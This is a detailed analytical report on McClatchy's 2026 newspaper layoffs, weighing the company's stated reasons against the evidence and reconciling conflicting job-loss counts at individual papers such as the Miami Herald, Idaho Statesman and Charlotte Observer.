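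Other causes affect the whole industry. What's New in Publishing lists a weakening reading habit, the cost of living and a sense among readers that news isn't useful to them. The last is close to what Farmer was describing. If people in Boise don't find the Statesman useful enough to pay for, its managers do have to change something, but that doesn't mean readers would find it more useful with fewer reporters.

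Print decline could account for most of the 41 percent, and search could have made the recent part worse. Farmer's conclusion about subscriber interest needs different evidence, such as a comparison of cancellation rates between people who read local government stories and similar people who don't.

### Which coverage subscribers wanted

McClatchy released no readership figures for the beats it cut, so outsiders can only compare the cuts with its stated aim. Tofel did this and could not work out what the company thought subscribers valued most, since it had dismissed sports, data, investigative, education, environment and local government reporters.

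Different towns want different things, so a sensible plan for each paper could look random across the chain. But some of the choices are hard to reconcile with Farmer's promise to invest in reporting that is "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate." Charlotte lost both of its investigative reporters. One was also the paper's only data reporter, whose regular articles on immigration arrests were popular with readers, according to NewsGuild-CWA. The union has an interest in saying so and gives no numbers, but the managers who told the Tacoma reporter that readers didn't care are not known to have given any either.

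Page views would be a poor guide to an article's value to the company. Someone may keep a subscription because the paper covers the city council, but read mostly about football. An article read by 2,000 subscribers who would otherwise have left might matter more to the company than one that 50,000 people clicked on from Google.

Tofel says the papers lost readers because they offered less each year, and that the new cuts will have the same effect. He compares this to selling smaller, less tasty candy bars and expecting sales to go up. His explanation is plausible, particularly after the loss of the Washington bureau. But like Farmer, he doesn't know how many readers would have stayed if McClatchy had spent more, and the internet was taking subscribers from local papers under all kinds of owners.

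His argument about where the company's rule leads is stronger. If consumer revenue keeps falling by 10 percent a year, another five years of flat spending would raise the cost per dollar of that revenue by the same 69 percent. By Farmer's reasoning that spending must follow consumer revenue, the company would have to cut again, and keep cutting for as long as revenue fell.

Tofel also pointed out that the quoted figures leave out advertising, which still pays for part of every newsroom. If advertising revenue fell more slowly than consumer revenue, the 69 percent overstates how much harder local news became for the company to fund. If it fell faster, local news became even harder to fund than the memo implies.

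### The answer to the Idaho guild

After the layoffs, the Idaho guild sent McClatchy a formal request for information. The company replied that the cuts were not due to an inability to pay wages, according to Mills Rodrigo, who obtained the response. He also writes that McClatchy has not cited financial headwinds, but this goes too far, since a 41 percent fall in consumer revenue is a headwind. Still, the reply is the closest McClatchy has come to officially stating that it could have afforded to keep the people it laid off.

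American labor law gives employers a strong reason to answer this way. In NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing Co. (1956), a union asked a steel company for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company offered 2.5 cents, said that anything more would put it out of business, and refused the union's request for financial records to support that claim. The Supreme Court held that an employer who claims it can't afford a demand, and then refuses to support the claim, may be failing to bargain in good faith. An employer that makes this claim doesn't automatically have to share its financial records, but it runs a real risk of having to.

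The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, later distinguished between employers that cannot pay and those that would prefer not to. A company that says it wants better margins, or that a job is no longer worth its cost, can usually keep its accounts private. Any lawyer advising McClatchy would have known this. A privately held company with undisclosed debts might well give the same answer whether it was comfortable or close to failure, so little can be inferred from the answer about its finances.

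The reply is consistent with Farmer's memo, however. Farmer wrote that subscriber interest did not justify paying for some of the reporters' work, but he never wrote that McClatchy could not pay them. Together, the two statements present the layoffs as a choice about where to spend money. The missing evidence on subscriber interest therefore matters more than it would if the company had run out of cash, because the stated reason for the layoffs depends on readers having lost interest in subjects such as city hall.

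Managers have been less careful elsewhere. Kristine Sherred says the company claimed to be short of money during the spring contract talks. On November 6, Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, told staff that one purpose of the coming restructuring, Project Catalyst, was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat," according to a recording obtained by Keierleber. He said this two months after the layoffs, and audience numbers had worsened over the year, but a business that needs cash to stay afloat in November was probably not financially comfortable in September. If a manager made the same remark at the bargaining table, a guild would have good grounds to ask for the company's accounts.

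### Attempts to reverse the layoffs

At the Idaho Statesman, some of the dismissed journalists hoped at first that McClatchy would take people back. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer who was laid off, told Columbia Journalism Review a week later that many subscribers had asked how they could help reverse the decision. Through NewsGuild's letter-writing campaign, *Ask McClatchy*, they could call on the company to undo the layoffs and invest in local news. Readers could also give to a GoFundMe appeal that Krutzig organized for the journalists' living expenses, *Help Idaho Statesman staff pay bills after McClatchy layoffs*.

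The subscribers had more leverage than a letter would suggest, because Farmer had justified the cuts by citing their lack of interest, but that leverage was awkward to use. Canceling in protest would lower consumer revenue and, by the company's reasoning, justify further cuts. If they kept paying, managers would take it as a sign that they accepted the thinner paper.

Clark also said the guild would go to arbitration very quickly if McClatchy used AI to make up for the missing staff. The lost jobs alone would not support an arbitration case.

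A member of Lexington's city council called the cuts an "absolute gutting" of the Herald-Leader, according to *'We're all worse for it'* (James, 2026), a report for the public radio station WUKY. The Louisville chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists published a statement of solidarity.

California came closest to giving McClatchy a financial reason to keep staff. Its legislature had passed a tax credit for news organizations that retain staff, and the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature when Tofel wrote on September 24. He estimated that the credit would have been worth about $325,000 a year to McClatchy if the company had kept the 18 or more newsroom jobs it cut in the state. That is roughly $18,000 a job, a fraction of what a reporter costs. McClatchy made the cuts without waiting to see whether the bill became law.

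None of these efforts is known to have brought anyone back. According to Keierleber, executives said little about local news at the November 6 town hall.

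## How many jobs were lost

McClatchy never said how many jobs it eliminated in September. Nearly every account gives the figure as "more than 90," which is the union's count of its own members who were laid off. That count leaves out managers and nonunion staff. It also leaves out frozen positions, which are vacant jobs a company decides not to fill, because nobody is dismissed when one is cut.

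### What the figure of 90 includes

The reported number of job losses looks better confirmed than it is because so many outlets published it. Poynter's tally on the day of the layoffs, quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Star Parent Company Suffers More Layoffs* (2026), used the unions' estimates. So did *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for the British trade site Press Gazette. Both reported cuts at 13 or more papers, which Poynter placed in eight states. The next morning, NewsGuild-CWA reported cuts at 17 publications. The early list was evidently incomplete, since papers in at least nine states lost staff: California, Florida, Idaho, Kentucky, Missouri, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington.

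Adding up the losses at individual papers is a better check. Miami lost 20 guild members, Lexington probably 12, Idaho 10, Charlotte about eight and the four Washington papers seven. The union also described at least four losses in Fort Worth and three each in Bradenton, Florida, and State College, Pennsylvania, which brings the sum to 67. Tofel's figure of 18 or more newsroom jobs in California raises it to about 85, not counting The Kansas City Star, which lost a team of reporters. Some of these numbers also come from the union, but the Lexington and Charlotte counts come from news reports. The union's total of "more than 90" fits these counts well, and nothing suggests that the union inflated it.

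The number of papers without a union is less certain. Mills Rodrigo gives 13, which equals the chain's 30 papers minus the 17 affected publications. If he calculated it that way, he assumed that every unionized paper lost someone. Starting from Tofel's 29 papers would give 12. The union had no members at the nonunion papers to report layoffs, so its count would be the same however many people those papers laid off. Mitchell (2026) writes in *McClatchy Media lays off 30% of workers*, an article in a University of Idaho student newspaper, that McClatchy owns only 17 publications. A reader of that article would wrongly conclude that the union's count covered the whole company.

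Jennifer Babich, a former breaking news editor at The Kansas City Star, told of earlier McClatchy layoffs in 2026 that "flew under the radar," according to Tobitt. Babich was among those laid off. The September figures do not include those layoffs, and Tobitt gives no number for them.

### Why there is no official total

Companies sometimes disclose a total later. Gannett, then the largest American newspaper chain, at first refused to say how many people it had laid off in August 2022. Poynter reported that it eventually disclosed about 400 layoffs and said it had also eliminated 400 open positions, so a count of layoffs alone would have missed half of the lost jobs. McClatchy's private owner has less reason to disclose a total than Gannett, which had public shareholders. McClatchy had still not given one when Mills Rodrigo wrote in October.

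Official layoff notices would help here because the federal notice law counts managers as well as union members. Employers covered by the law must notify the state, and many states post the notices online. But even the highest published count for a single McClatchy paper, 28 layoffs in Miami, is below the federal threshold of 50. Layoffs of 50 to 499 people require notice only if they also make up at least a third of the site's full-time staff.

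California's law doesn't have the federal one-third condition, but it also applies only when at least 50 people are laid off at a single establishment. McClatchy's known newsroom cuts in the whole state came to about 18, so the company may have had no duty to file a notice anywhere. Cuts to advertising or other business staff at the same sites could change that. So could a second round of layoffs, because federal law generally adds together layoffs at one site within 90 days unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. Another 22 dismissals at the Miami paper by early December would have brought its total to 50.

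Older notices show how large a cut must be to enter these records. WARN Firehose, a site that collects the notices, lists 124 workers at The Kansas City Star and 71 in Miami on its page *The McClatchy Layoffs*. As of July 2026, the page's latest McClatchy entry was from 2020, even though the company had since closed four magazines and its Washington bureau. Some notices could be listed under another company name.

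### Thirty percent or forty

The union said it had lost 40 percent of its McClatchy members to layoffs. Noveck attributed a figure of 30 percent to the union the same day, but linked to a page with 40 percent in its headline. Both reports gave the same number of layoffs, so the percentages must have been based on different membership totals, about 225 for the 40 percent figure and 300 for the 30 percent figure.

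The union does not appear to have published a correction. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *McClatchy Lays Off 40% Of Its Unionized Workers* still used the union's higher figure on September 14. Mitchell used 30 percent three days later. The union's later letter-writing appeal repeated the number of layoffs, but its summary gave no percentage.

The reporter wrote 30 percent but linked to a page headlined 40 percent. The union may well have provided a newer figure, or the 30 could be a slip. The 40 percent might have come from an old membership list, or from confusion with the losses at the worst-hit papers, which Poynter put at "upwards of 40%" of newsroom staff.

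Figures from the Northwest are consistent with a national share of either 30 or 40 percent. The regional guild said that McClatchy had laid off 33 percent of its members at five papers, according to Idaho News 6. That matches the 17 layoffs it counted and the 52 members the guilds there had in May. If the national share was 40 percent, the other papers together lost about 42 percent of their members (73 of 173). If it was 30 percent, they lost about 29 percent (73 of 248). Losses varied widely even within the region. Washington lost seven of the 31 guild members that West reported in May, or 23 percent, while Idaho lost nearly half.

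Thirty percent is somewhat more likely because Noveck's report came after the union's post, but "30 to 40 percent" is a reasonable estimate until the union publishes its membership. Both figures exclude managers and staff at nonunion papers, so neither is a share of McClatchy's whole newsroom staff.

### The Miami Herald

Published counts of the jobs lost in Miami range from 25 to 32. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the paper laid off 25 people, including five managers and 20 guild members, or roughly a quarter of the newsroom. Noveck's anonymous source counted 32, including four frozen positions. Tobitt counted 20 layoffs and ten vacant positions, and described the total of 30 as more than a third of editorial roles.

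The 20 guild members are probably the 20 layoffs in Tobitt's count. The other ten can't all have been vacancies if Noveck's source was right that only four positions were frozen. But five managers and four frozen positions make nine, which is close. An early report may have taken a total of about 30, subtracted the 20 known guild layoffs and assumed that the rest were empty jobs. That would also explain why Carol Marbin Miller, the Herald's deputy investigations editor, spoke of "30 slots" on the day.

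The two layoff counts, 25 and 28, still differ by three people. Those three could be managers whom Columbia Journalism Review had not heard about, or employees outside both the guild and management. The higher count comes from one unnamed person, but that person separated layoffs from frozen positions, so they are less likely to have confused the two. McClatchy laid off at least 25 people in Miami, and perhaps 28. The paper lost about 30 jobs, including frozen positions.

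Most of the apparent disagreement between the two reports' shares comes from one counting people and the other counting positions. If the newsroom had 88 positions, the 25 people laid off would be 28 percent of them, which a writer might round to a quarter, and the 30 lost positions would be 34 percent, just over a third. The actual size of the newsroom is unpublished, and the two reports may have treated El Nuevo Herald, the Spanish-language sister paper, differently.

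### The Idaho Statesman

Sources on the Idaho layoffs agree more closely on the number of jobs lost than on the size of the newsroom. Columbia Journalism Review reported that ten of 22 guild members lost their jobs, or 45 percent. Mills Rodrigo reported that ten of 18 reporters did, or 56 percent, along with three of the four editors, leaving a staff of nine. Mitchell attributes the ten-of-18 figure to the NewsGuild, so both counts of the guild's losses may have come from union members.

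Mills Rodrigo's numbers are consistent with one another, since 18 reporters and four editors make 22 people, and 22 minus 13 is nine. The regional figures suggest that Columbia Journalism Review's figure of 22 for the guild's membership was about right, and that it did not count the whole staff by mistake. The Northwest guilds had 52 members in May, 31 of them in Washington, which leaves 21 in Idaho.

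A count of "reporters" could easily have left out a few photographers and columnists in the guild. In that case, the Statesman had about 26 people before the layoffs (22 guild members and four editors) and 13 afterwards. But some members may have left over the summer, and Boise's public radio station reported that the paper had lost more than half its newsroom, which fits a staff of 22 better than one of 26. The paper therefore lost 13 people and kept between nine and 13.

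### Counts by paper

The table gives the published counts for the papers discussed here. Where a share is a percentage, it is calculated from the reported numbers.

| Paper | Number | What is counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Herald | 25 | 20 guild members, 5 managers | Roughly a quarter of the newsroom | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Miami Herald | 32 | 28 layoffs, 4 frozen positions | Not given | Noveck |
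| Miami Herald | 30 | 20 layoffs, 10 vacant positions | Over a third of editorial roles | Tobitt |
| Idaho Statesman | 10 | Guild members | 45% of 22 members | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Idaho Statesman | 13 | 10 reporters, 3 editors | 59% of 22 staff | Mills Rodrigo |
| Lexington Herald-Leader | 13 | 10 reporters, 2 visual journalists, 1 editor | A majority of positions | WKYU |
| The Charlotte Observer | About 8 | Journalists | Not given | LoGiurato |
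| Four Washington papers | 7 | Reporters | 23% of 31 guild members | NewsGuild-CWA, West |
| Fort Worth Star-Telegram | At least 4 | Reporters | Not given | NewsGuild-CWA |
| Bradenton Herald | 3 | Journalists, one of whom also edited | Half the staff | NewsGuild-CWA |
| Centre Daily Times | 3 | News reporters | 60% of 5 news reporters | NewsGuild-CWA |

The number of layoffs is a poor guide to how badly a newsroom was hit. Bradenton, one of the smallest papers, lost three people to Charlotte's eight or so, but those three were half its staff. Early reports also understated the worst cases. On the afternoon of the layoffs, Patton put the losses at some papers, including those in Kentucky, at up to 30 percent or a third. Public radio later counted 13 people laid off in Lexington, a majority of the positions there.

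### The likely total

The union's figure of more than 90 is the most reliable part of any total. Reports from Miami, Idaho and Lexington add nine managers and editors, if the Lexington editor was outside the guild, as the usual division between guild members and management suggests. That brings the number of people laid off to at least 100.

Other papers may have lost managers too. Miami, Idaho and Lexington together lost about one manager for every five guild members. If the whole chain lost managers at that rate, it would have lost about 19 along with the 90 guild members, for a total of around 110 people. That rate is probably too high for the whole chain, because those three papers had some of the deepest cuts and at least one small paper, the Centre Daily Times, kept its managing editor.

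Frozen positions count as lost jobs, although nobody was dismissed from them. Miami had four to ten, depending on the source. Including those, McClatchy eliminated roughly 105 to 120 jobs at its unionized papers, though vacancies elsewhere could raise the total.

An estimated 100 to 110 people were laid off at McClatchy's unionized papers. There is no good basis for estimating cuts at the papers without a union, so the available evidence supports a minimum of about 100 layoffs across the company but no maximum. If 13 of the non-union papers had lost two people each, for example, the total would be about 125 to 135.

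## Jobs lost at the papers in the South and East

McClatchy has not published a list of the jobs it eliminated, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from laid-off workers and their colleagues. The day after the layoffs, NewsGuild-CWA posted workers' descriptions of the losses at their own papers. The workers wanted to alarm readers and probably picked examples that would do so. But anyone in a newsroom could easily disprove a false claim that it had lost its city hall reporter, so the union's lists of roles are probably more reliable than its predictions about coverage. For several papers, other news outlets published names or numbers that can be used to check the union's lists.

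### Miami Herald

The Miami Herald had the largest reported cut in the chain, about 30 jobs including frozen positions.

The union said the jobs lost at the paper included its City Hall reporter, every reporter covering Broward County, the entire audience team, the only video producer and the only female photographer. Noveck reported these losses for the Associated Press but attributed them to the union, so the story doesn't independently confirm them.

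Other reports support parts of it. In *Massive Layoffs at Miami Herald and El Nuevo Herald*, Alvarez (2026) draws on The New York Times and the news site Florida Politics. Alvarez reports that those who lost their jobs include Tess Riski, the City Hall reporter; Alie Skowronski, presumably the photographer on the union's list; and two people from the sports desk, deputy sports editor Andre Fernandez and columnist Michelle Kaufman. Fernandez may have been one of the five managers laid off in Miami.

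According to Alvarez, the Herald no longer has a reporter dedicated to Miami or Miami Beach, or anyone who covers only politics. This account goes further than the union's description, because Miami Beach is a separate city with its own mayor and commission. The known cuts do not include a reporter assigned to Miami-Dade County, which contains both cities and runs the airport, the seaport and the transit system. Reporters on other beats can still attend a Miami commission meeting when they expect a big vote, but nobody has the job of reading every agenda to identify those votes in advance.

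Broward County, directly north of Miami-Dade, has nearly two million people and includes Fort Lauderdale. The union did not say how many reporters the Herald had there. The Broward cut fits the company's reasoning better than the other Miami cuts do, because the county has its own daily, the South Florida Sun Sentinel. A manager told to pay only for reporting that other publishers would find hard to copy could sensibly start where a rival has a newsroom. The argument is much weaker for coverage of Miami's city hall, since the Herald is, as Lewis put it, "Miami's biggest news team."

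An audience team promotes finished stories to readers. It typically writes newsletters and social media posts, chooses what leads the website and studies what people read. A company worried about subscribers would seem to need such a team. McClatchy may have moved this work to a central team or given it to the remaining editors, but it has not said which, or who will make the Herald's videos.

About seven more of the lost jobs were at El Nuevo Herald. That still leaves as many as a dozen people laid off in Miami whose roles are not public.

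Published figures imply that between 50 and 75 people remained in the Herald's newsroom. One of them is Carol Marbin Miller, who has worked there for 26 years. She told The New York Times, in remarks that Alvarez quotes, that the remaining staff would be too few to cover even a fraction of what the market demands. That can't be literally true of a staff this size, but the paper did lose whole areas of coverage.

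### Bradenton Herald

The Bradenton Herald serves Manatee County, on Florida's Gulf Coast. According to NewsGuild-CWA, the only source on the paper's losses, McClatchy laid off three of the six people on staff, leaving one editor and two reporters.

The paper lost a photojournalist who had documented life in the county for 27 years. It also lost an accountability reporter who covered the city and county governments as well as breaking news, and a journalist who split their time between editing and reporting on local government, the environment, water quality and development.

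Two of the three therefore covered local government, and the union says nobody is left to do it. That is a slight overstatement, because either of the two remaining reporters could still go to a county commission meeting. But they now have to cover crime, courts, schools, storms and everything else in a county of about 400,000 people.

Water quality is a serious subject there. In 2021, a leak at Piney Point, a former fertilizer plant in the county, forced people from their homes. Officials released about 215 million gallons of polluted water into Tampa Bay to keep a reservoir from collapsing. A reporter who had been following the site could have explained the danger on the first day, without having to learn the site's history during the emergency.

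The loss of a part-time editor also leaves only one editor to assign and check all the work. The union says no professional photographer or videographer is left, so reporters will have to take their own pictures or use someone else's.

### The Charlotte Observer

Independent reports from Charlotte closely match LoGiurato's count of about eight layoffs. Mecia (2026), in *McClatchy's biggest misstep*, an analysis for the local newsletter The Charlotte Ledger, gives at least eight, or about a quarter of the newsroom. Altieri (2026), in *After another blow, the state of local news in Charlotte*, which introduces a discussion on the public radio station WFAE, also gives a quarter. The number may have been nine, since McGlade's fundraising page for the laid-off staff, *Help Charlotte Observer Journalists Through Job Loss*, puts it at "nearly 10."

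About 25 people remained, according to Mecia, down from nearly 300 at the paper's peak about 20 years earlier. The eight layoffs in September account for only about 3 percent of the jobs the Observer's newsroom has lost since then. But they did more damage than the same cuts would have done at the peak, because a newsroom of 300 can lose eight people and still have someone covering every major subject.

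Most details about who lost their jobs come from colleagues. NewsGuild-CWA and McGlade both list reporters who covered education, public safety and transportation, but neither says whether anyone else still covers those subjects. The remaining 25 probably include editors, photographers and sports writers as well as news reporters, so some of those subjects may well have no reporter.

McClatchy also laid off an award-winning photographer who had worked on an investigation of police conduct in the case of a Black 16-year-old found hanging in a churchyard.

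The loss of investigative reporting is clearer, because both of the Observer's investigative reporters lost their jobs. They had joined the paper in October 2025, and the union says they exposed bad doctors, assaults on city bus drivers, a fraudulent log-cabin company and the police department's poor work on the churchyard case. One of them was also the only data reporter, who managed the paper's election data and helped the rest of the newsroom with numbers and charts. McClatchy eliminated that job less than eight weeks before the midterm elections.

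Amber Gaudet, whom McClatchy laid off hours after her log-cabin investigation appeared, was almost certainly one of the two. Gaudet had shared the story on LinkedIn and called it the kind of work "our communities needed," according to LoGiurato. Her layoff probably had little to do with the story, though the timing looks careless. McClatchy notified people at 17 publications on one day, so it must have chosen the names in advance, and there is no sign that anyone checked them against the publishing schedule.

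Greg Farmer's memo presented the layoffs as the result of five years of investment in local reporters, but the two investigative reporters had been at the Observer for 11 months. Investigations often take months to report, and a subscriber who likes one may not have to decide whether to renew until the following year. McClatchy can therefore have learned very little from these two reporters' work about whether investigations keep subscribers in Charlotte.

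Mecia also looked at whom the company was hiring. In 2026 the Observer created the job of "food insider," who shares restaurant meals in Instagram videos. In August, McClatchy advertised for two influencers, one for college sports and one for Saltwater South, a lifestyle brand covering the Gulf Coast, the Carolinas and Florida. Each job paid up to $106,000 a year, which Mecia says is more than most McClatchy reporters earn. That spring, the company had refused to go above $52,000, about half as much, for the minimum salary of existing staff in Washington State. The size of the gap suggests that managers expected growth to come from influencers, though an advertised maximum and a contractual minimum aren't directly comparable.

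Mecia argues that McClatchy spent a decade pursuing clicks, which earn little advertising money, when it should have been building a business that readers would pay for. The Ledger sells subscriptions in the same city, so Mecia has a stake in that view. Three influencer-style jobs across a chain of this size are also weak evidence of a strategy. McClatchy could reasonably answer that a popular food presenter attracts a younger audience that an education reporter never reached. The company has published no evidence of whether that audience subscribes.

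### Lexington Herald-Leader

WKYU reported that a statehouse reporter for Kentucky Public Radio had found that McClatchy laid off 13 people at the Lexington Herald-Leader: seven news reporters, three sports reporters, two visual journalists and one editor. Alvarez, citing Florida Politics, puts the newsroom at 23 people before the layoffs. If so, the paper lost 57 percent of its newsroom staff and kept ten people.

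Six of the 13 spoke publicly about losing their jobs. Adrian Paul Bryant covered Lexington's city government, Hannah Pinski covered politics, Piper Hansen covered business, and Alex Acquisto covered health and politics. Tessa Duvall was the politics editor, and Jared Peck reported on high school sports. The other seven would be three news reporters, two sports reporters and the two visual journalists, whose subjects are not public.

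The Herald-Leader's politics staff lost at least an editor, a full-time reporter, and Acquisto, who divided her time between politics and health. Acquisto, who had been at the paper for seven years, argued that the layoffs would hurt all of Kentucky. As a former employee, she has reason to see it that way, but the paper did cover state government as well as its own city. It has won three Pulitzer Prizes in the past four decades.

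WKYU reports that the Lexington paper has two reporters left to cover city and state government. Lexington merged its government with Fayette County's in 1974, which makes the work a little easier because reporters have one council to follow where many cities would have two. But Kentucky's legislature meets in Frankfort, almost 30 miles away, and begins its regular session each January. If one reporter spends the session there, the other has to cover Lexington's government alone.

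Neither McClatchy nor Jeremy Chisenhall, the Herald-Leader's new executive editor, answered the radio reporter's questions, so readers had no public explanation of who, if anyone, would take over coverage of health, business or high school sports.

### Centre Daily Times

McClatchy laid off three of the five news reporters at the Centre Daily Times, which covers Penn State University's hometown of State College, Pennsylvania, and the surrounding county. The public broadcaster WPSU confirmed the layoffs in Reddy (2026), *McClatchy cuts three Centre Daily Times reporters*. The description of the reporters' work comes from NewsGuild-CWA.

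The education and business reporter covered the area's school districts and was often the first to report restaurant openings. The "town and gown" reporter covered Penn State and the government of State College. The local government and development reporter covered the county commissioners and 34 of the county's 35 municipalities.

State College is the remaining municipality, so the layoffs left every local government in the county without an assigned reporter. Coverage of the smaller ones must already have been thin. If each of the 34 held one public meeting a month, the reporter would have had more than one to attend every working day. In practice, a reporter on such a beat reads agendas, keeps up with officials by phone and goes to the meetings that seem important, which still takes time every week.

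McClatchy cut the town and gown reporter while Penn State was preparing to close seven of its Commonwealth Campuses, the branches it runs around the state, and State College was working on the first major rewrite of its zoning code in more than 50 years. Zoning rules determine what owners can build, which in a university town affects how much student housing goes up and where. Routine coverage of meetings is most useful while officials are still drafting the rules, because that is when residents can influence them most easily.

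A managing editor, a visuals editor, two news reporters and one sports reporter remained. The paper had recently won a dozen Keystone Awards, Pennsylvania's journalism prizes. It had also reported on a cocaine-trafficking ring linked to a Penn State fraternity, which drew national attention. Its workers said in the union's post that they had struggled to cover everything even before the layoffs. A big criminal case could now occupy one of the two news reporters for weeks.

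### The State and The News & Observer

At least two more papers in the Carolinas had layoffs. McClatchy laid off four reporters and a photographer at The State in Columbia, South Carolina, according to FITSNews' *Fresh Layoffs Rock S.C. Media* (2026). FITSNews is an independent outlet that covers South Carolina, but some of its information came from The State's guild.

Sammy Fretwell had covered the environment in South Carolina for 31 years, and the state's press association named him its journalist of the year in 2017. Lucy Valeski covered state politics and government. Both announced their layoffs online. The guild named the other three: the reporters Zak Koeske and Morgan Hughes and the photographer Joshua Boucher, one of the pool photographers at Alex Murdaugh's first murder trial. Pool photographers share their pictures with other news organizations, usually because a courtroom doesn't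 have space for every organization's photographer.

FITSNews doesn't give Koeske's or Hughes's beat, or the number of people who remained at The State, so it is unclear whether the paper kept another politics reporter to cover the legislature in its own city. The environment beat is a more definite loss. Fretwell wrote that McClatchy had eliminated the job of environmental reporter, which suggests that the paper did not plan to hire a replacement.

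McClatchy's notice to those it laid off supports this reading. The company wrote that the decision was "not a reflection of the individual's performance or contributions." Employers often write this, and it protects them in a dispute. But it also means that, by the company's own account, Fretwell lost his job because McClatchy no longer wanted to pay for his position.

McClatchy laid off three journalists at The News & Observer in Raleigh on September 10, according to Hyman's fundraising page, *Support Laid-Off News & Observer Journalists*. Hyman promises to divide the money evenly among the three. The page is decent evidence of the layoffs, since colleagues and donors would notice if they were invented. But Hyman doesn't name the journalists, specify whether they were reporters, editors or photographers, or give the number of staff who remained.

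### Papers with no confirmed cuts

No job cuts are confirmed at McClatchy's other papers in the region: The Island Packet on Hilton Head Island, The Beaufort Gazette, The Sun News in Myrtle Beach and The Herald in Rock Hill, all in South Carolina; The Herald-Sun in Durham, North Carolina; and the Sun Herald in Biloxi, Mississippi. The Herald-Sun shares reporting with The News & Observer, so the layoffs in Raleigh may have affected Durham readers even if no one on The Herald-Sun's own staff lost a job.

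McClatchy had no Georgia papers left to cut, since it had sold both of them in July.

Layoff figures for nonunion papers are not public (Velie, 2026, *McClatchy guts SLO Tribune newsroom, part of nationwide layoffs*), so the lack of confirmed layoffs at these papers is weak evidence that none took place. A small paper could have lost one or two people without any other news outlet noticing. Even in Raleigh, a state capital with several other newsrooms, the clearest record of the layoffs is a fundraising page with a $3,500 goal to help with groceries and bills.

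## Jobs lost at the papers in the Midwest, Texas and the West

Union members again supplied most of the detail about the papers farther west. Other news outlets covered the layoffs in Boise, Fresno and Kansas City, but they often took their numbers from union officers, so two matching accounts may come from the same person. The least information is available about The Sacramento Bee, the paper the company grew from, and a few smaller papers where it is unclear whether anyone lost a job.

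### Idaho Statesman

McClatchy laid off ten reporters and three of the four editors at the Idaho Statesman in Boise. Nine people remained, according to Mills Rodrigo, though the number would be closer to 13 based on the guild's membership figure.

At most nine of the ten people described as reporters were news or sports reporters. Columbia Journalism Review describes one of the ten, Bryan Clark, as an opinion columnist. The number may have been lower, because the Statesman's guild also includes photographers, who Idaho News 6 reported joined the May walkout with reporters and columnists.

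Few details are public about what the laid-off reporters covered. Mitchell writes that, according to the guild, they had investigated state employees and a local hospital. The guild also said that the Statesman was no longer the largest newsroom in Idaho. That is plausible for a paper that had just lost at least half its staff, but Mitchell doesn't name the larger newsroom or give its size.

Boise is the state capital, so the Statesman covers Idaho's government as well as the city's. The laid-off journalists' last day, October 11, came 23 days before an election for governor. The legislature begins its regular session each January. By Mills Rodrigo's count, the paper has eight reporters left. At least one probably covers sports, since Michael Lycklama, the sports reporter who chairs the union, doesn't appear to have been laid off.

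The loss of the editors may matter as much. Before September the paper had one editor for every four or five reporters, and now it has one for eight. That editor has to assign and check the stories, decide which ones are worth a week of a reporter's time, and review any articles from the content scaling agent. A single editor can keep up with short daily stories, but an investigation of a hospital is harder because the editor has to go through the documents with the reporter and consider the legal risk while still editing the daily stories.

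### The four Washington papers

Seven reporters lost their jobs at McClatchy's four papers in Washington State, five of them in Tacoma and surrounding Pierce County. The county is the state's second most populous, with more than 900,000 people. Mills Rodrigo and Noveck both report the total, which Noveck attributes to the union. The figure for Tacoma and Pierce County comes from NewsGuild-CWA.

According to the union, The News Tribune in Tacoma no longer has a reporter dedicated to city hall, the county government or the local schools. Mills Rodrigo describes city hall and schools as one reporter's job, so the paper had apparently combined those two large beats before the layoffs, and the three uncovered beats don't necessarily mean that three reporters left. The reporter who covered both city hall and schools already had to choose between a council meeting and a school board meeting when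 both mattered.

Kristine Sherred, the food reporter who chairs the state's guild, told Mills Rodrigo that the staff were "utterly confused" about how a local paper could carry on without city hall coverage. Sherred is a union officer and so can't independently confirm the union's list, but works in the newsroom and would know if a colleague had taken over the beat.

The union describes two other lost jobs that were probably in Tacoma. One belonged to the investigative reporter who was told that readers didn't care, and the other to a sports reporter who had spent decades with McClatchy and had twice been Washington's sports reporter of the year. The union says only one person is left to cover student athletes.

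Cutting the sports job is hard to reconcile with Greg Farmer's promise to keep reporting that subscribers value and competitors can't easily copy. Television, national sports sites and the leagues themselves cover professional teams much more than high school teams, and high school players' families are likely subscribers. The union says this reporter had a loyal following but gives no readership figures. A following built over decades may consist largely of older print readers, a shrinking part of the business.

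It also predicts that the suburbs and rural towns around Tacoma will become "a veritable news desert." Researchers normally use that term for a county with no local news outlet, but Pierce County, where Tacoma is, still has The News Tribune. It is still reasonable to worry about coverage outside Tacoma. The county has more than 20 cities and towns, each with its own council, and a paper with nobody assigned to Tacoma's city hall is unlikely to cover the smaller councils regularly.

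The last two jobs on the union's list were outside the Tacoma area. The region near the Canadian border, which The Bellingham Herald covers, lost a reporter whom the union calls an environmental watchdog. Whatcom County, in that region, has two oil refineries on its coast. In 2024 the state began a court case to settle who may take water from the Nooksack River basin. The case affects farms, tribes, cities and thousands of private well owners. Such a case can last for years with few dramatic days, so it suits a reporter who follows it continuously. The Tri-City Herald, in the southeast of the state, lost its only Spanish-speaking reporter.

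No known description of a lost job clearly refers to The Olympian, the paper in the state capital. Five jobs in Pierce County, one in Bellingham and one in the Tri-Cities already make seven, yet Mills Rodrigo writes that all three papers outside Tacoma lost critical roles. One of the five Pierce County jobs may have served both the Tacoma and Olympia papers, since the cities are only about 30 miles apart, or Mills Rodrigo may have been generalizing.

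The four papers had 31 guild members in May. If nobody else had joined or left since then, about 24 remained, an average of six a paper. Tacoma's staff is probably well above that average, which would leave very few people at the smallest of the other papers.

### The Fresno Bee

Weaver (2026) reported in *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs* that McClatchy laid off seven reporters and one editor at The Fresno Bee. Weaver, who writes for the Fresno nonprofit newsroom Fresnoland, got the number from Josh Tehee, a Bee reporter who co-chairs the paper's guild. GV Wire, another Fresno news outlet, also reported that seven reporters were laid off, though it may have had the same source.

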